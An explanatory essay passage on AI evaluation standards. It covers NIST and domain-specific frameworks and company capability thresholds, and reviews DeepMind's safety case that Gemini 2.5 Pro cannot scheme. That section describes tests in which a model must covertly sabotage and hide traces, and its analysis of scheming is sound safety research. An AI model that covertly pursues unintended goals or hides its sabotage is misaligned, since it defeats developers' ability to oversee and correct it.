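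NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, also limits its guidance to automated evaluations. The guidance covers practical matters such as running elicitation experiments, writing test code and finding bugs in it. Most of this would be as useful for testing a model on law as on chemistry. For example, a bug that marks every blank answer as correct would invalidate either test.

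Common rules would also suit statistics. A second NIST publication distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ and need separate calculations, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. NIST demonstrated its methods on 22 models and three benchmarks. The methods often give a more precise margin of error than current techniques, but only if the evaluator specifies the statistical model correctly, which includes knowing which questions resemble each other.

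Two newer NIST projects set some parts of an evaluation centrally and leave others to organisations or specialists. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method that organisations use to build their own assessments instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". The stages are the same for everyone, but each organisation decides what it needs to measure. In the second project, NIST tests models on data that their developers can't see. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, specialists can submit datasets and tasks in their own fields, beginning with quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST compares models using the same metrics.

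Biologists are better suited than NIST to writing the genomics questions, and NIST to keeping them secret. But using the same metric in different fields doesn't make the scores equivalent. An accuracy of 95% might be excellent for a tool that suggests genes for further study but unacceptable for one that decides which emergency calls need an ambulance.

### Rules for particular domains

Some standards apply to a single field. One is STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025 after consulting 23 experts. It sets out what developers should disclose about benchmarks of chemical and biological capability so that outsiders can judge whether a test was rigorous. A company could follow it completely and still report a weak test, but readers would be able to see the weakness.

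Medical researchers have had such guidelines for longer. CONSORT is a general checklist for reporting randomized trials, and CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items for trials of AI systems. Researchers have to describe several details, including what skills users need, how people and the system interact, and what the system got wrong. These details explained the gap between the models and their users in Bean and colleagues' trial. Medicine has other guidelines for prediction models and for early tests in clinics, so the rules vary with the type of study even within one field.

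A specialised test can still come with too broad a claim. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Scale AI developed it with a NIST centre and kept the data private. About 30 models averaged roughly 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. Scale's research lead said one aim was to study how much a model can help a novice. Accuracy on questions doesn't show how much a model helps its user, as the medical trial demonstrated.

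Companies' own thresholds vary even more by field. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the label "High" separately for each of three areas. The last column of the table is an inference from the type of claim, not part of OpenAI's framework.

| Area | What makes a model "High" | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | It gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | A trial of novices with and without the model |
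| Cybersecurity | It automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious vulnerabilities | A verified attack in a realistic test environment |
| AI research | It helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Measurements of researchers' work with and without it |

A "High" rating in any of the areas means that OpenAI will respond with stronger safeguards. A model rated "High" in two areas isn't necessarily equally capable in both.

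OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken precautions when the evidence was uncertain. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, its published report on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI (February 2026) treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a weapons threshold. Companies need a default for such cases because the evidence is often too weak to show either that a model can do something or that it can't. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, was too imprecise to settle the matter either way.

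Precautionary safeguards can also block legitimate biologists and security researchers. A threshold can also be too specific to reflect everything that matters. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, and someone who read only the second would underestimate the model.

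Anthropic's evidence about its models' ability to do AI research has changed as the models have improved. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the company's automated tests for them to rule out the next capability threshold, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff. The staff know the work well, but they have an interest in the answer. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them, as developers did in METR's first software trial when they estimated its effect on their own speed.

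The EU's Joint Research Centre proposes a more uniform system that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks for each of the four main risks. Only some models would go through the more rigorous and expensive tests. This saves money, but if the cheap tests miss 20% of dangerous models, the expensive ones can catch at most the other 80%.

### One rule applied to a safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting). It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Part of the evidence was that the model did poorly on tests of stealth and of situational awareness, roughly the ability to learn and use facts about its own circumstances.

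*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people that took about four person-months. Two of the reviewers used confirmation theory to weigh the test results. For each claim, they asked whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, a comparison central to Bayes's theorem. The same question can be asked of any claim and any evidence, so the review was a small trial of a general standard.

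They found moderate support for the claim that the model didn't show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. The results for situational awareness followed the same pattern.

The rule helped the reviewers separate strong tests from weak ones. In one stealth test, the model had to find an opportunity for sabotage, carry it out and hide the traces. A very stealthy model should have done better, so failure was informative. Another test required a long strategy of rule-breaking, and a stealthy model could fail it because it planned badly. The reviewers also noticed that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model must realise that it needs to change a configuration file, so they counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven.

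Barrett and colleagues nevertheless recommend the exercise only if time permits. They found it valuable but report that "the outputs were not directly useful". They gave their verdicts in words such as "moderate" rather than as probabilities, because probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disagreements were also about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use.

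A hypothetical calculation shows how much these problems matter. Suppose a model fails all eleven tests, as a model without situational awareness certainly would. One reviewer thinks a model with situational awareness would fail each test half the time, and treats the tests as independent. A second agrees about the rate but thinks the eleven tests amount to only three distinct ones. A third also counts three, but thinks even an aware model would fail each one 80% of the time because the tests require other skills.

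| Reviewer's assumptions | How many times more likely the failures are without the ability |
|---|---|
| Eleven independent tests, 50% failure rate | 2,048 |
| Three independent tests, 50% failure rate | 8 |
| Three independent tests, 80% failure rate | about 2 |

All three reviewers apply the rule correctly to the same results, but they disagree. They would have to study the tests and the model to find out who is right, and a final figure would only summarise what they had already concluded from that study. The rule still helps them see what to study.

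DeepMind also hadn't said how much confidence its claim needed, so a reader who learned that the support was "weak" couldn't tell how far short it fell. The reviewers judged that the decision called for very rigorous evidence because the harm could be severe, Google might use the model widely and scheming would be hard to control. They noted that for systems capable of severe harm, engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the calculation for runs without a success, that would take about 3 billion independent runs, so they wanted other kinds of evidence alongside tests of behaviour.

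DeepMind could fairly answer that this is too strict if the safety case was a research exercise. The reviewers couldn't establish whether the company had used it to decide on deployment. The trial of the rule was also small. Two people applied it to one argument, with little access to the developer. Another team with better data on similar models might get more useful numbers.

### Common standards and local ones

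The main argument for common standards is that they make results comparable. If two companies test their models with different tools, budgets and scoring, a regulator can't tell whether a lower score means a less dangerous model. This argument supports shared rules on elicitation and reporting, which the European chapter already includes.

Common standards also make it harder to choose a favourable test. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of appearing safe on any one test. A company that runs five independent tests and reports only the best result has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one that makes the model appear safe. If a regulator names the test in advance, the chance stays at 20%.

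The argument for domain-specific standards is that a uniform test may be irrelevant to the claim. A question set can't replace a trial with novices, but such a trial isn't needed to show that a model broke into a server. A uniform test would also be widely distributed, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests. He therefore thinks governments need tests of their own. Scale sells such tests, but the history of SWE-bench Verified supports his point about overfitting.

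Regulators can get much of the benefit of both a general standard and field-specific tests. They could require every developer to name its tests, settings and pass marks before running them, and to report all the results, while leaving biologists and security experts to choose the tests. This would guard against selective reporting without making everyone use the same questions.

A general standard wouldn't determine how strict the pass marks should be, because that depends on how much loss a mistake would cause and who would bear it. Under the European chapter, companies propose and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. A company bears most of the loss from restricting a harmless model, but much of the loss from a disaster would fall on other people. If releasing a dangerous model causes 99 times as much loss as restricting a harmless one, and the company would bear only a tenth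 of that larger loss, it would be in the company's interest to restrict a model when the probability of danger exceeds about 9%, while the threshold for society as a whole would be 1%.
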